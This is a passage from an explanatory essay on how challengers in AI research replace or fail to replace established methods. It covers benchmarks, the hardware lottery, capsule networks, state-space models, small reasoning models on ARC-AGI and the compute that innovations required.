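A group with a better method still has to convince people who have good reasons to doubt it. Koch and Peterson's history shows how hard this was before benchmarks. From the 1960s, the research agency DARPA gave a few leading AI laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. The laboratories followed rival theories of intelligence and had no agreed way to choose between them. By the 1980s, DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded, and judged presentations partly by how nervous the speakers looked.

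In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Researchers would run their programs on recordings they had not seen, and the program that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All entrants had to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN Technologies. Hidden Markov models later became part of the established method in speech recognition, but linguists then dismissed them as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly, and it won decisively the next year, when DARPA invited five more teams.

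The competitors had agreed beforehand on the task, the recordings and how to count errors, so nobody had to accept BBN's view of language to accept its results. Critics could still call the method crude, but they had to explain why it made fewer errors. A score also doesn't depend on who submitted the program, so an unknown group can get a hearing that its reputation or arguments would not have earned.

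Shared datasets extended this opportunity to people without a DARPA grant. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put several datasets online for anyone to download. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, acceptance might have taken many more years. But the field must already care about the benchmark. The Swiss group's victories before AlexNet had little effect.

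### How a contest can narrow a field

Koch and Peterson argue that the mechanism that let challengers into the field later helped to keep them out. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods were popular at different times, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian networks, which represent knowledge as linked probabilities. Accuracy mattered most, but reviewers also valued other things. Many papers included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave an advantage to methods that learned from little data. Tables showing only accuracy have since largely replaced these plots.

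In the roughly 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 that Koch and Peterson analysed, research on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013, while the number of papers on other families of methods stayed about the same. Because the field as a whole was growing exponentially, the other families' share shrank rapidly. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. If researchers need a record score to publish in the best venues, the safest plan is to take the method that holds the record and modify it slightly.

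Later work describes further narrowing. Bao and colleagues compared NeurIPS and ICML with ICLR, a conference that LeCun, Bengio and others founded in 2013 for deep learning, and found that the three conferences' topics grew steadily more alike. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, add that transformers narrowed the choice again, because vision and language researchers, who had used different kinds of neural network, increasingly used the same one.

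Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because they had dominated for about 25 years before 2012, and several families of methods flourished under them for most of that time. Koch and Peterson accept this, and attribute much of the change to neural networks gaining more than their rivals from extra data and computing power. Large companies had both, and they had little reason to explore anything else. It is hard to say how much variety would have survived if reviewers had kept asking for learning curves.

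Small groups now need more resources to take part in AI research. In the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez argues that reviewers often expect large models and exhaustive experiments before they take an idea seriously. Large laboratories can divide this work among many people, but small groups can't. The paper does not measure how many good ideas are lost this way, but the complaint is plausible, and it suggests that well-funded groups can have an advantage even when anyone may compete.

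### Code, data and skills

A record score changes more people's work if they can reproduce it, as they could with the Toronto group's public code. Koch and Peterson report that industrial laboratories then began routinely publishing papers and releasing code and test datasets, which kept academics working on problems that interested companies and training the companies' future employees.

The companies mostly gave away what was not scarce. According to Yoshua Bengio, as relayed by Koch and Peterson, models changed little in those years and the value lay in the companies' private datasets. Openness can also reduce the variety that produces challengers, because fewer people keep working on alternatives when everyone can download the best method on the day it appears. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that arrangements that preserve variety can also delay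 agreement on a theory that works.

Skills also carry over between fields. Someone who could train a neural network to recognise objects already knew much of how to train one for speech or translation, and Sutskever moved from vision to translation within two years. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that vision researchers, who once needed special training to understand papers on language, can now read them easily because both groups use transformers. But this helps a new method only if it keeps the shared tools. A method that did away with backpropagation would be at a disadvantage, because nearly everyone would have to start again.

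### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost out to other approaches for decades, until video games created a mass market for GPUs, which happened to suit them.

Hardware may now be holding back spiking neural networks, which researchers have proposed as an alternative since the 1990s. Their units respond only when their inputs change, as biological neurons do, which saves a great deal of energy. Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute the networks' lack of success largely to the difficulty of running them on standard hardware.

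When a method fails to spread, it is hard to tell whether the idea was bad or the available hardware and software didn't suit it. Nobody knows how well spiking neural networks would perform if they had received as much investment in chips and software as ordinary ones have. But the outcome isn't purely luck, because a group that wants its method to spread quickly can choose one that runs well on machines people already own. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, dropped recurrence partly to make better use of GPUs.

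### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave another explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that during 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He says built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler program that searches or learns on a large scale does better.

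If this is right, it explains how a few outsiders can beat a whole field: the winning method doesn't need the expertise they lack. But it also implies that the winners will tend to be whoever has the most computing power, which is less encouraging for small teams. A small team could win in 2012 because two consumer graphics cards happened to be enough.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in the same year that people were still building knowledge into their systems. The shared filters of a convolutional network, for example, reflect its designers' knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton's claim is also hard to test, because he doesn't say how long "eventually" might be and all the examples are cases where the general method won. It seems safest to treat the lesson as a warning against relying on expert knowledge that more data could replace,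 rather than as a law.

### AlphaFold 2: neither small nor poor

These explanations come largely from the same few successes in vision and language, so a case from another science is a useful check. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Biologists have long tried to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids alone. Since 1994 they have compared their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers give entrants only the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published, so nobody can tune a program to the answers.

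The main score averages four percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that the program places within $d$ ångströms of their true position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom. The organisers consider a score of around 90 comparable to an experimental result. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it scored 87, where DeepMind's own first version had won two years earlier with just under 60.

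This case has much in common with the earlier ones. The field trusted the test, and the training data came from a public archive of protein structures that experimenters had been filling since the 1970s. DeepMind was a newcomer that had first entered in 2018, and its researchers brought attention mechanisms from language processing. Other groups followed quickly. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, after hearing DeepMind outline its approach at the contest's conference, and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy within about eight months. DeepMind also released AlphaFold 2's code, and most of the leading entries in the next contest, in 2022, built on it.

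The 2021 paper, however, has 34 authors, 19 of whom are listed as equal contributors, and they worked for one of the richest companies in the world. Being new to the problem evidently mattered more than having a small team.

AlphaFold 2 also counts against a strict reading of Sutton's lesson, because its designers built in a lot of biology and geometry. The program compares a protein with its relatives in other species, since amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. Its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, relies less on such comparisons and drops some of the built-in geometry, so the lesson may still hold in the long run.

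### Which conditions were necessary?

| Condition | AlexNet | Transformer | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test run by others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ran well on existing chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No stake in the established method | Yes | No, Google used it | Yes |
| Ten or fewer authors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside a large company | Yes | No | No |

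A small team, independence and freedom from any stake in the old method aren't necessary for replacing it quickly, because each has been absent from at least one quick success. They still help by making an unpopular bet more likely.

The conditions that all three cases share are more likely to be necessary, but three cases can't prove that they are, and one condition is already too strong. GPT-3 convinced many language researchers without any contest, when they tried it on their own problems, so a field probably just needs evidence that doubters can check for themselves. A benchmark is the easiest way for strangers to provide it. Suitable hardware does look necessary, because nobody can demonstrate a method they can't run at a useful size. Public data is very helpful to a group that can't collect its own. Released code speeds up adoption, but Baker's laboratory managed without it.

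Some of these conditions have weakened as the leading laboratories publish less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and hardware, and DeepMind withheld the code of AlphaFold 3 for six months after publishing the paper. An unknown group can still post a high score on a public benchmark. But it can no longer make the kind of comparison that helped the transformer, in which two systems used the same amount of compute and one was clearly better. If the details of the best existing model are secret, an outsider can't tell how much of the model's score comes from its method and how much from its data or size.

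In Zollman's model, less communication preserves variety among researchers who start with different beliefs. Laboratories that keep secrets from one another while pursuing the same approach add little variety. The secrecy is also one-sided, because a large laboratory can read whatever a small group publishes and test it at a scale the group can't afford. If the method works, its inventors may not benefit most from it.

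## Why do most challengers fail to replace the established method?

Comparing AlexNet, the transformer and AlphaFold 2 shows what these successful methods had in common, but not how many failed methods had the same advantages. Drawing conclusions from successes alone is an error called survivorship bias.

At NeurIPS 2017, one paper introduced the transformer and another, *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), presented capsule networks as a possible successor to convolutional networks. Both teams worked at Google. The capsule team had only three members, and one of them, Hinton, had already helped to replace the established methods in computer vision once. Someone choosing between the two papers that year could reasonably have bet on capsules, but hardly anyone uses them now.

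Nobody seems to have counted how many challengers fail. A fair count would track every new method published in a given year. The failure rate must be high, though, because researchers propose many methods and a field has only one established method at a time.

A challenger can replace the established method, have its useful parts absorbed by it, or fall into disuse. Disuse isn't always permanent. Neural networks came back twice, and The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* notes that researchers had worked out most of the basic ideas before the second comeback.

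### Capsule networks: disuse

An ordinary unit in a neural network outputs one number, which might indicate how strongly a picture seems to contain a nose. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length gives the probability that the nose is there, and its direction encodes properties such as position, size and tilt. If a nose capsule and a mouth capsule predict a face in the same place at the same angle, a face is probably there. A network that has learned how parts fit together should recognise a face from an unfamiliar angle, which convolutional networks do badly unless they have seen many examples.

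Sabour and colleagues put this into practice with a procedure called routing by agreement:

1. Each capsule $i$ multiplies its output $u_i$ by a learned matrix $W_{ij}$ to predict the output of every capsule $j$ in the next layer, $\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij} u_i$.
2. Capsule $j$ adds up the predictions it receives, using weights $c_{ij}$, and shrinks the total to a length below one:

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, \hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\lVert s_j \rVert^2}{1 + \lVert s_j \rVert^2}\, \frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j \rVert}$$

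3. If the prediction from capsule $i$ points the same way as $v_j$, the network increases $c_{ij}$. Each capsule's weights add up to one, so its connections to other capsules weaken.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3, usually for three rounds in total.

The early results were good. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with more than four times as many parameters. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, its error rate was 5.2%, against 8.1% for a convolutional network. On digits with slight rotations and distortions that were absent from the training data, the capsule network was 79% accurate, while a comparable convolutional network was 66% accurate.

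Capsule networks had more trouble with photographs. An ensemble of seven had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, barely better than the Swiss group's 11.2% from five years earlier. Sabour and colleagues put this down partly to the backgrounds. A capsule network tends to model everything in a picture, and the backgrounds of photographs vary too much for a network of reasonable size.

Many groups tried to improve capsule networks, but by 2023 the best one had classified 60.07% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a single guess (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, 2023). A single AlexNet had done about as well in 2012, and by 2023 the best transformers and convolutional networks had passed 90%.

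Poor software support was one obstacle. In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) describe this problem in their own work on capsules. Programmers had tuned standard GPU software for a small set of common operations, but capsules needed different ones. The easiest workaround was to build capsules from the common operations, but this moved about a hundred times as much data through memory as necessary.

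But the routing also failed to do what its designers intended. Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 different capsule networks and looked for the hierarchy of parts and wholes. In a typical network with 16 capsules per layer, capsules in the second and third layers sent their output to fewer than two targets on average, whatever the picture showed. By the fourth layer, only about six of the 16 capsules were still active, because the others had received too weak a training signal to learn anything. Other groups had found that routing did not improve accuracy. The 2017 results contained a hint of this. Three rounds of routing did no better on MNIST than one unless the researchers also trained the network to redraw the digit.

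Faster software would have let people try more variants, and one of them might have worked. But faster software would not have fixed the original design, so the design was probably the bigger problem.

### State-space models: absorption

The computation needed for self-attention grows with the square of a text's length. When generating text, a transformer also has to store a key and a value for every earlier token in every layer. State-space models avoid both problems by summarising everything so far in a fixed-size state.

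Early versions updated the state in the same way whatever the input, and they were weak on text. *Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, made the update depend on the current token, so that a network could learn to retain a name and ignore a filler word. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the version used in its successor, Mamba-2. In simplified form,

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \tilde{x}_t\, b_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = H_t\, c_t$$

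where $H_t$ is the state after token $t$. The network computes $a_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the input, and it sets how much of the old state survives. The product $\tilde{x}_t b_t^{\top}$ adds information about the new token, and $c_t$ selects what to read out. The millionth token takes no more work than the first. The update is also linear in the old state, so a GPU can process many positions at once during training, which older recurrent networks did not allow.

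The drawback of state-space models is weaker recall. Suppose a text lists thousands of names and telephone numbers and then asks for one of the numbers. A transformer still has the keys and values for every entry and can look up the right one. A state-space model has to keep all the numbers in a fixed-size state, because the request comes after the list. A state of $B$ bits can take at most $2^B$ values, so if the list is long enough, different lists must produce the same state, and the model will get some numbers wrong. Decay limits recall sooner, because with $a_t = 0.99$ at every step, only about 0.004% of a token's contribution remains after 1,000 more tokens.

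Developers have dealt with this by building hybrids, which use state-space layers for most of the network and attention for the rest. With attention in one layer out of eight, a model stores an eighth as many keys and values but can still look up an exact number. AI21 Labs and NVIDIA have released hybrid LLMs, and *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) tries the same mixture in a very small network. Leading laboratories often keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't tell how widely they use hybrids. Two researchers have clearly influenced how language models handle long texts, but hybrids keep attention and are still trained to predict the next token.

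### Small reasoning models and ARC-AGI

Some recent challengers aim to do without large models. Their developers usually test them on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a program learns something new from a few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The program has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions.

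In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a company in Singapore, published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Their model, HRM, has 27 million parameters, compared with 671 billion for the LLM DeepSeek R1. Its brain-inspired design pairs a slow network, intended for planning, with a fast one for details. After training on examples from only 960 puzzles, HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while DeepSeek R1 scored 15.8%. Social media posts about HRM drew more than four million views.

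The foundation that runs the benchmark then tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* explains how its researchers changed one part of the system at a time to find out where the score came from:

- They replaced the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, and the score fell by no more than about five points. The brain-inspired design therefore contributed little.
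- They varied the outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in for another try. Allowing one round of refinement added 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled the score.
- They trained HRM only on the example pairs from the 400 puzzles used in the test, leaving out the other 560 puzzles. It still scored 31%, so most of its ability came from practising those particular puzzles.

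HRM depends on this practice because, when it answers, it receives only the new grid and a number identifying the puzzle, not the puzzle's examples. It learns which rule belongs to each number during training. The researchers never trained it on the answers to the test grids, so this wasn't cheating, but HRM cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training.

Four months later, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's Montreal laboratory showed that a much simpler model did better. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network $f$ with 7 million parameters. For a puzzle $x$ it holds a current answer $y$ and a set of intermediate results $z$, and it updates them in turn:

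$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \ \text{ six times, then } \ y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

TRM runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. After about three days of training on four H100 GPUs, it scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper won first prize among 90 submissions to the foundation's 2025 competition.

When Jolicoeur-Martineau enlarged TRM from two layers to four, its accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because 1,000 training puzzles were too few for the larger network. The version that did best at Sudoku, which had no attention, solved none of the mazes in another test. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, TRM also relies on identification numbers and on a vote among its answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) attributes a substantial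 part of TRM's score to the altered copies and the voting.

Pathway, a company developing alternatives to the transformer, removed the need for identification numbers in 2026. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, present a model with 150 million parameters that reads a puzzle's examples one by one into a memory $S$. It then refines its working state $H$ with the help of that memory:

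$$S_t = U(S_{t-1}, D_t), \qquad H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S_K)$$

where $D_t$ is example $t$ and $K$ is the number of examples. The weights stay fixed, so BDH-CQ can attempt puzzles it has never trained on. Its training data were the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, several public collections of similar ones, and private examples. It scored 29.5% on the public evaluation set.

Engdahl and colleagues also made new puzzles to see where the model fails. The model could extend a line or copy a shape over longer distances and more times than in the examples. It could sort up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but got only one of 24 grids right with eight bars. When one of the examples also had eight bars, it got 13 right.

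| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (2025) | 27 million | 40.3% public, 32% hidden | 5.0% public, 2% hidden | $1.48 |
| TRM (2025) | 7 million | 44.6% public | 7.8% public | $1.76 |
| BDH-CQ (2026) | 150 million | 29.5% public | – | $0.0007 to $0.0027 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort (2026) | Not published | 34.2% | – | $0.04, later about $0.008 |
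| GPT-6.2 (2026) | Not published | 98.5% | 95.8% | – |

The small models cost more to run than their size suggests. HRM and TRM cost more than a dollar per puzzle because they have to train on the puzzles they will answer. Pathway's headline figure for BDH-CQ is $0.0007 per puzzle, about an eleventh of what Luna, a small OpenAI model, cost after a price cut. But another run in the paper with the same score cost $0.00265 per puzzle, about a third of Luna's cost. OpenAI's price also has to cover more than the hardware. Two of the paper's co-authors did the audit that confirmed the score. Pathway keeps details of the design and training secret, so other researchers can't analyze BDH-CQ the way ARC Prize analyzed HRM.

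Leading LLMs are far more accurate than the small models. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Even in 2025, the small models had beaten only some LLMs. A preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% about six months before HRM appeared, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, although OpenAI had trained it on most of the public training puzzles. LLMs can now also handle the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for retaining earlier reasoning. HRM and TRM turn one grid into another, so they would have to be redesigned to play these games at all.

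### Why the established method is hard to beat

A challenger has to beat the established method as it will be a few years after the work begins. In October 2025, TRM scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of the 4.9% scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. Thirteen months later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. AlexNet had an easier target because progress in hand-designed vision systems had stalled, while transformers have kept improving.

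Success on a small test is also weak evidence that a method will work on harder problems. MNIST digits have plain backgrounds, which suited capsules. A Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, which suited the version of TRM that failed at mazes. Researchers with little money have to start with small tests, and many will therefore find methods whose advantage depends on the test being small.

Software and chips also handicap challengers, a problem Sara Hooker describes more generally as the "hardware lottery". A team can sometimes overcome this by writing its own GPU code, as Gu and Dao did for Mamba, but many inventors of new methods lack the skills to do so.

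If a challenger contains a good idea, large laboratories can usually adopt it without giving up their existing methods. The most valuable part of HRM was repeated refinement, which also works with LLMs. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Poetiq wrote a program that makes Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. This raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues expect developers to build general versions of such programs into their commercial models. LLM developers have also adopted Muon, a new rule for updating weights, while keeping the transformer. Such adoption can still be a considerable success for a method's inventor, but it leaves the large laboratories in the lead.

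### Telling an early winner from a dead end

Many of these objections would have applied to the first deep networks for speech and translation, which were only slightly better than the established methods, or worse. Sabour and colleagues defended capsules on similar grounds in 2017. They compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, which had good theoretical arguments behind them but needed many small improvements before they could beat a mature technology.

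They were right that a weak start doesn't rule a method out. It is no reason for optimism either, because most failures start weakly too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of every 100 challengers will eventually win, and that both look marginal at first, along with 90 of the other 98. The chance that a marginal-looking challenger will win is then

$$\frac{2}{2 + 90} \approx 2.2\%,$$

hardly more than the 2% for challengers in general. To do better, people need evidence that differs between future winners and failures.

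The most useful evidence of whether a challenger can win is probably how fast it improves with more data and compute. Error often falls roughly as a power of compute $C$, so that $E = A\,C^{-\alpha}$. A challenger that starts with twice the error of the established method can still overtake it if its $\alpha$ is larger. If the challenger's exponent is 0.2 and the established method's is 0.1, the challenger catches up after a 1,024-fold increase in compute. If its exponent is only 0.15, it needs roughly a millionfold increase. A small group can estimate these exponents with a series of modest experiments, although they may change at larger sizes. TRM has scaled poorly so far, since adding layers made it worse, but this may be because it had too few training puzzles.

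It also matters whether the new idea produces the gain. In speech recognition, comparing networks of equal size showed that depth was responsible. ARC Prize made the equivalent comparison for HRM and found that the hierarchy contributed little. A promising method should also work on new kinds of problems without a redesign for each one, as BERT did across language tasks. Outsiders should be able to confirm this on hidden tests.

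Small recursive models haven't yet failed the way capsules did. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) lists at least seven follow-up designs, and Engdahl and colleagues cite a billion-parameter version of HRM that does well on language and mathematics. They also write that in early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, their own architecture improved with scale much as transformers do, but they give no figures. Those figures, alongside results from a transformer trained with the same data and compute, would be much better evidence than a low price per puzzle.

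## How much computing power does a breakthrough need?

A small group can test whether a new method works only if it can afford the experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power such experiments required for 36 innovations. All were used in, or inspired, the pretraining (initial training on text) of Llama 3, from Meta, or DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were leading open models when released, and their developers had described the training in detail.

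For each innovation, Barnett estimated up to two quantities for the paper that introduced it. Total compute is the FLOP used to train every model for the paper, including those trained only for comparison. Hardware capacity is the combined speed of the chips, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). For the transformer, total compute is $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than twice what the paper's larger translation model alone needed. The eight GPUs could do about 85 TFLOP/s. At full speed, which real programs never reach, they would have finished all the paper's experiments in five and a half days.

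| Innovation | Purpose | Year | Origin | Total FLOP | TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits rare words into pieces | 2015 | University | $9.0 \times 10^{18}$ | 23 |
| Transformer | Replaces recurrence with attention | 2017 | Company | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 85 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's memory needs among many GPUs | 2019 | Company | Negligible | 50,000 |
| SwiGLU | Replaces simpler functions such as the ReLU | 2020 | Company | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 1,440 |
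| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size against amount of data | 2022 | Company | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ | Unknown |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 2022 | University | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2,540 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | Ends training on the best text | 2024 | University | $1.25 \times 10^{23}$ | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the stored keys and values | 2024 | Company | $1.56 \times 10^{23}$ | Unknown |

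Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the results were still right. Some still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, and another method for dividing a model among GPUs used nearly ten times as many.

For the other 27 innovations, the compute used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Compute per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation roughly doubled each year.

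DeepSeek's own work shows how far this growth went. Three of its five catalogued innovations from 2024 used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. For multi-head latent attention, the ratio to the transformer is

$$\frac{1.56 \times 10^{23}}{4.0 \times 10^{19}} = 3{,}900.$$

DeepSeek's experiments on latent attention would have taken the transformer team's machine 58 years, even at full speed. Yet latent attention changes only one part of the transformer, which replaced a whole family of networks, so the computing power used to find a method is a poor guide to its importance. DeepSeek probably used more because it was about to train a very large model and wanted to test the parts thoroughly first.

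### Cheap inventions from rich companies

Of the 36 innovations, 21 took less than $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, roughly the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. By Barnett's labels, 29 of the 36 came from industry and seven from academia. Six of the seven academic innovations were below the GPT-2 threshold, as were 15 of the 29 industrial ones, so most of the low-compute innovations came from companies.

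Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's authors, published SwiGLU alone, and the experiments needed little computing power, but he did the work at a large company, Google. Academic researchers sometimes have access to very large machines too. One university paper in the catalogue, on splitting long texts across chips, used hardware equal to about 400 H100s.

These labels probably understate what universities contributed. Developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for its model. Without those five, the academic share is seven of 31, still less than a quarter. Each paper has only one label, which hides collaborations. Barnett also did not count the earlier research behind each innovation, so the attention mechanism, which came mainly from a university in Montreal, has no entry of its own.

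*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, examined which companies the innovations came from. It took innovations from a survey of language models, traced each to its earliest paper, and checked which of the ten largest publicly documented models used it. Google, not counting DeepMind, had originated 14 innovations, with 55 adoptions in total across the ten models. OpenAI had originated five, with 19 adoptions, and Meta three, with 13. Innovations from each company appeared in about four of the ten models on average, so Google led because it had produced more of them.

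Cottier and colleagues left purely academic innovations out of this comparison, including Adam, a widely used rule for updating weights. Their figures therefore can't show how companies compare with universities. They also warn that their choice of innovations was somewhat arbitrary. If they hadn't counted prompting a model with examples as an innovation, Meta would have ranked above OpenAI.

Google had some of the largest computers in the industry, but it also employed many researchers, and these counts cannot separate the two advantages. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that laboratories with the most compute are likely to innovate at least as fast as the rest, because they can run more experiments and pay for the best people. DeepSeek is the main counterexample, and a shortage of chips may have pushed it towards efficient methods such as latent attention. But DeepSeek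 is short of compute only in comparison with companies like OpenAI, and few university groups could use $10^{23}$ FLOP to test one component.

Inventing a method also takes much less computing power than building a leading model with it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or 500,000 times the compute of all the experiments in the transformer paper. The small amount of compute needed to invent a method is therefore weak evidence that someone could train a superintelligence on one consumer chip.

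### What the estimates leave out

Barnett could count only the experiments that researchers reported. The estimates leave out attempts that failed before publication, including many of the transformer team's trial versions, and later papers in which other people showed that a method still worked in larger models. They are therefore a lower bound on the compute people used, but not on the compute that was necessary, since a group with less might have chosen its experiments more carefully.

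Company accounts give an idea of how much exploration normally goes uncounted. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of training the models they released. In 2024, OpenAI spent 9.6% of this money on final training runs and the rest on experiments, generating training data and models it never released. The share for final runs was about 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. These shares are rough, and they describe whole models instead of single inventions. The gap is probably smaller in FLOP than in money, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

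If the same ratio of about ten to one applied to the transformer paper, the whole project would have used $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, still a small fraction of what DeepSeek reported for latent attention alone. Uncounted experiments could considerably change the estimate for any one invention, but they are unlikely to overturn the finding that some important methods took little computing power to discover.

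### Gains that grow with scale

A small experiment can also give a misleading answer. An earlier analysis of hundreds of language models estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, reduced it by a combined factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text and one further change to the architecture raised this to about 76, which left a factor of 290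 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some methods save more compute in larger models. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017, in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. For both kinds of network, error fell toward 1.9, the estimated minimum for any model, and the amount above 1.9 was proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's lead grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, they estimate that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

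The other improvement that grew with scale was the Chinchilla rule. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended using most additional compute for larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the amount of data should grow just as fast as the model. At the 2023 budget, this saved a further factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together saved 2.6. The total is about 3,360. Because the savings multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

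$$\frac{\log(352 \times 3.7)}{\log 3{,}360} \approx 0.88.$$

The transformer and the scaling rule from the Chinchilla study account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They are at opposite ends of the range of computing power in Barnett's catalogue. The transformer took $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to introduce, and the Chinchilla study took about 2,600 times as much. Later researchers traced OpenAI's original mistake about scaling partly to the small size of the models in its experiments, so even a rich laboratory can draw the wrong conclusion from small tests.

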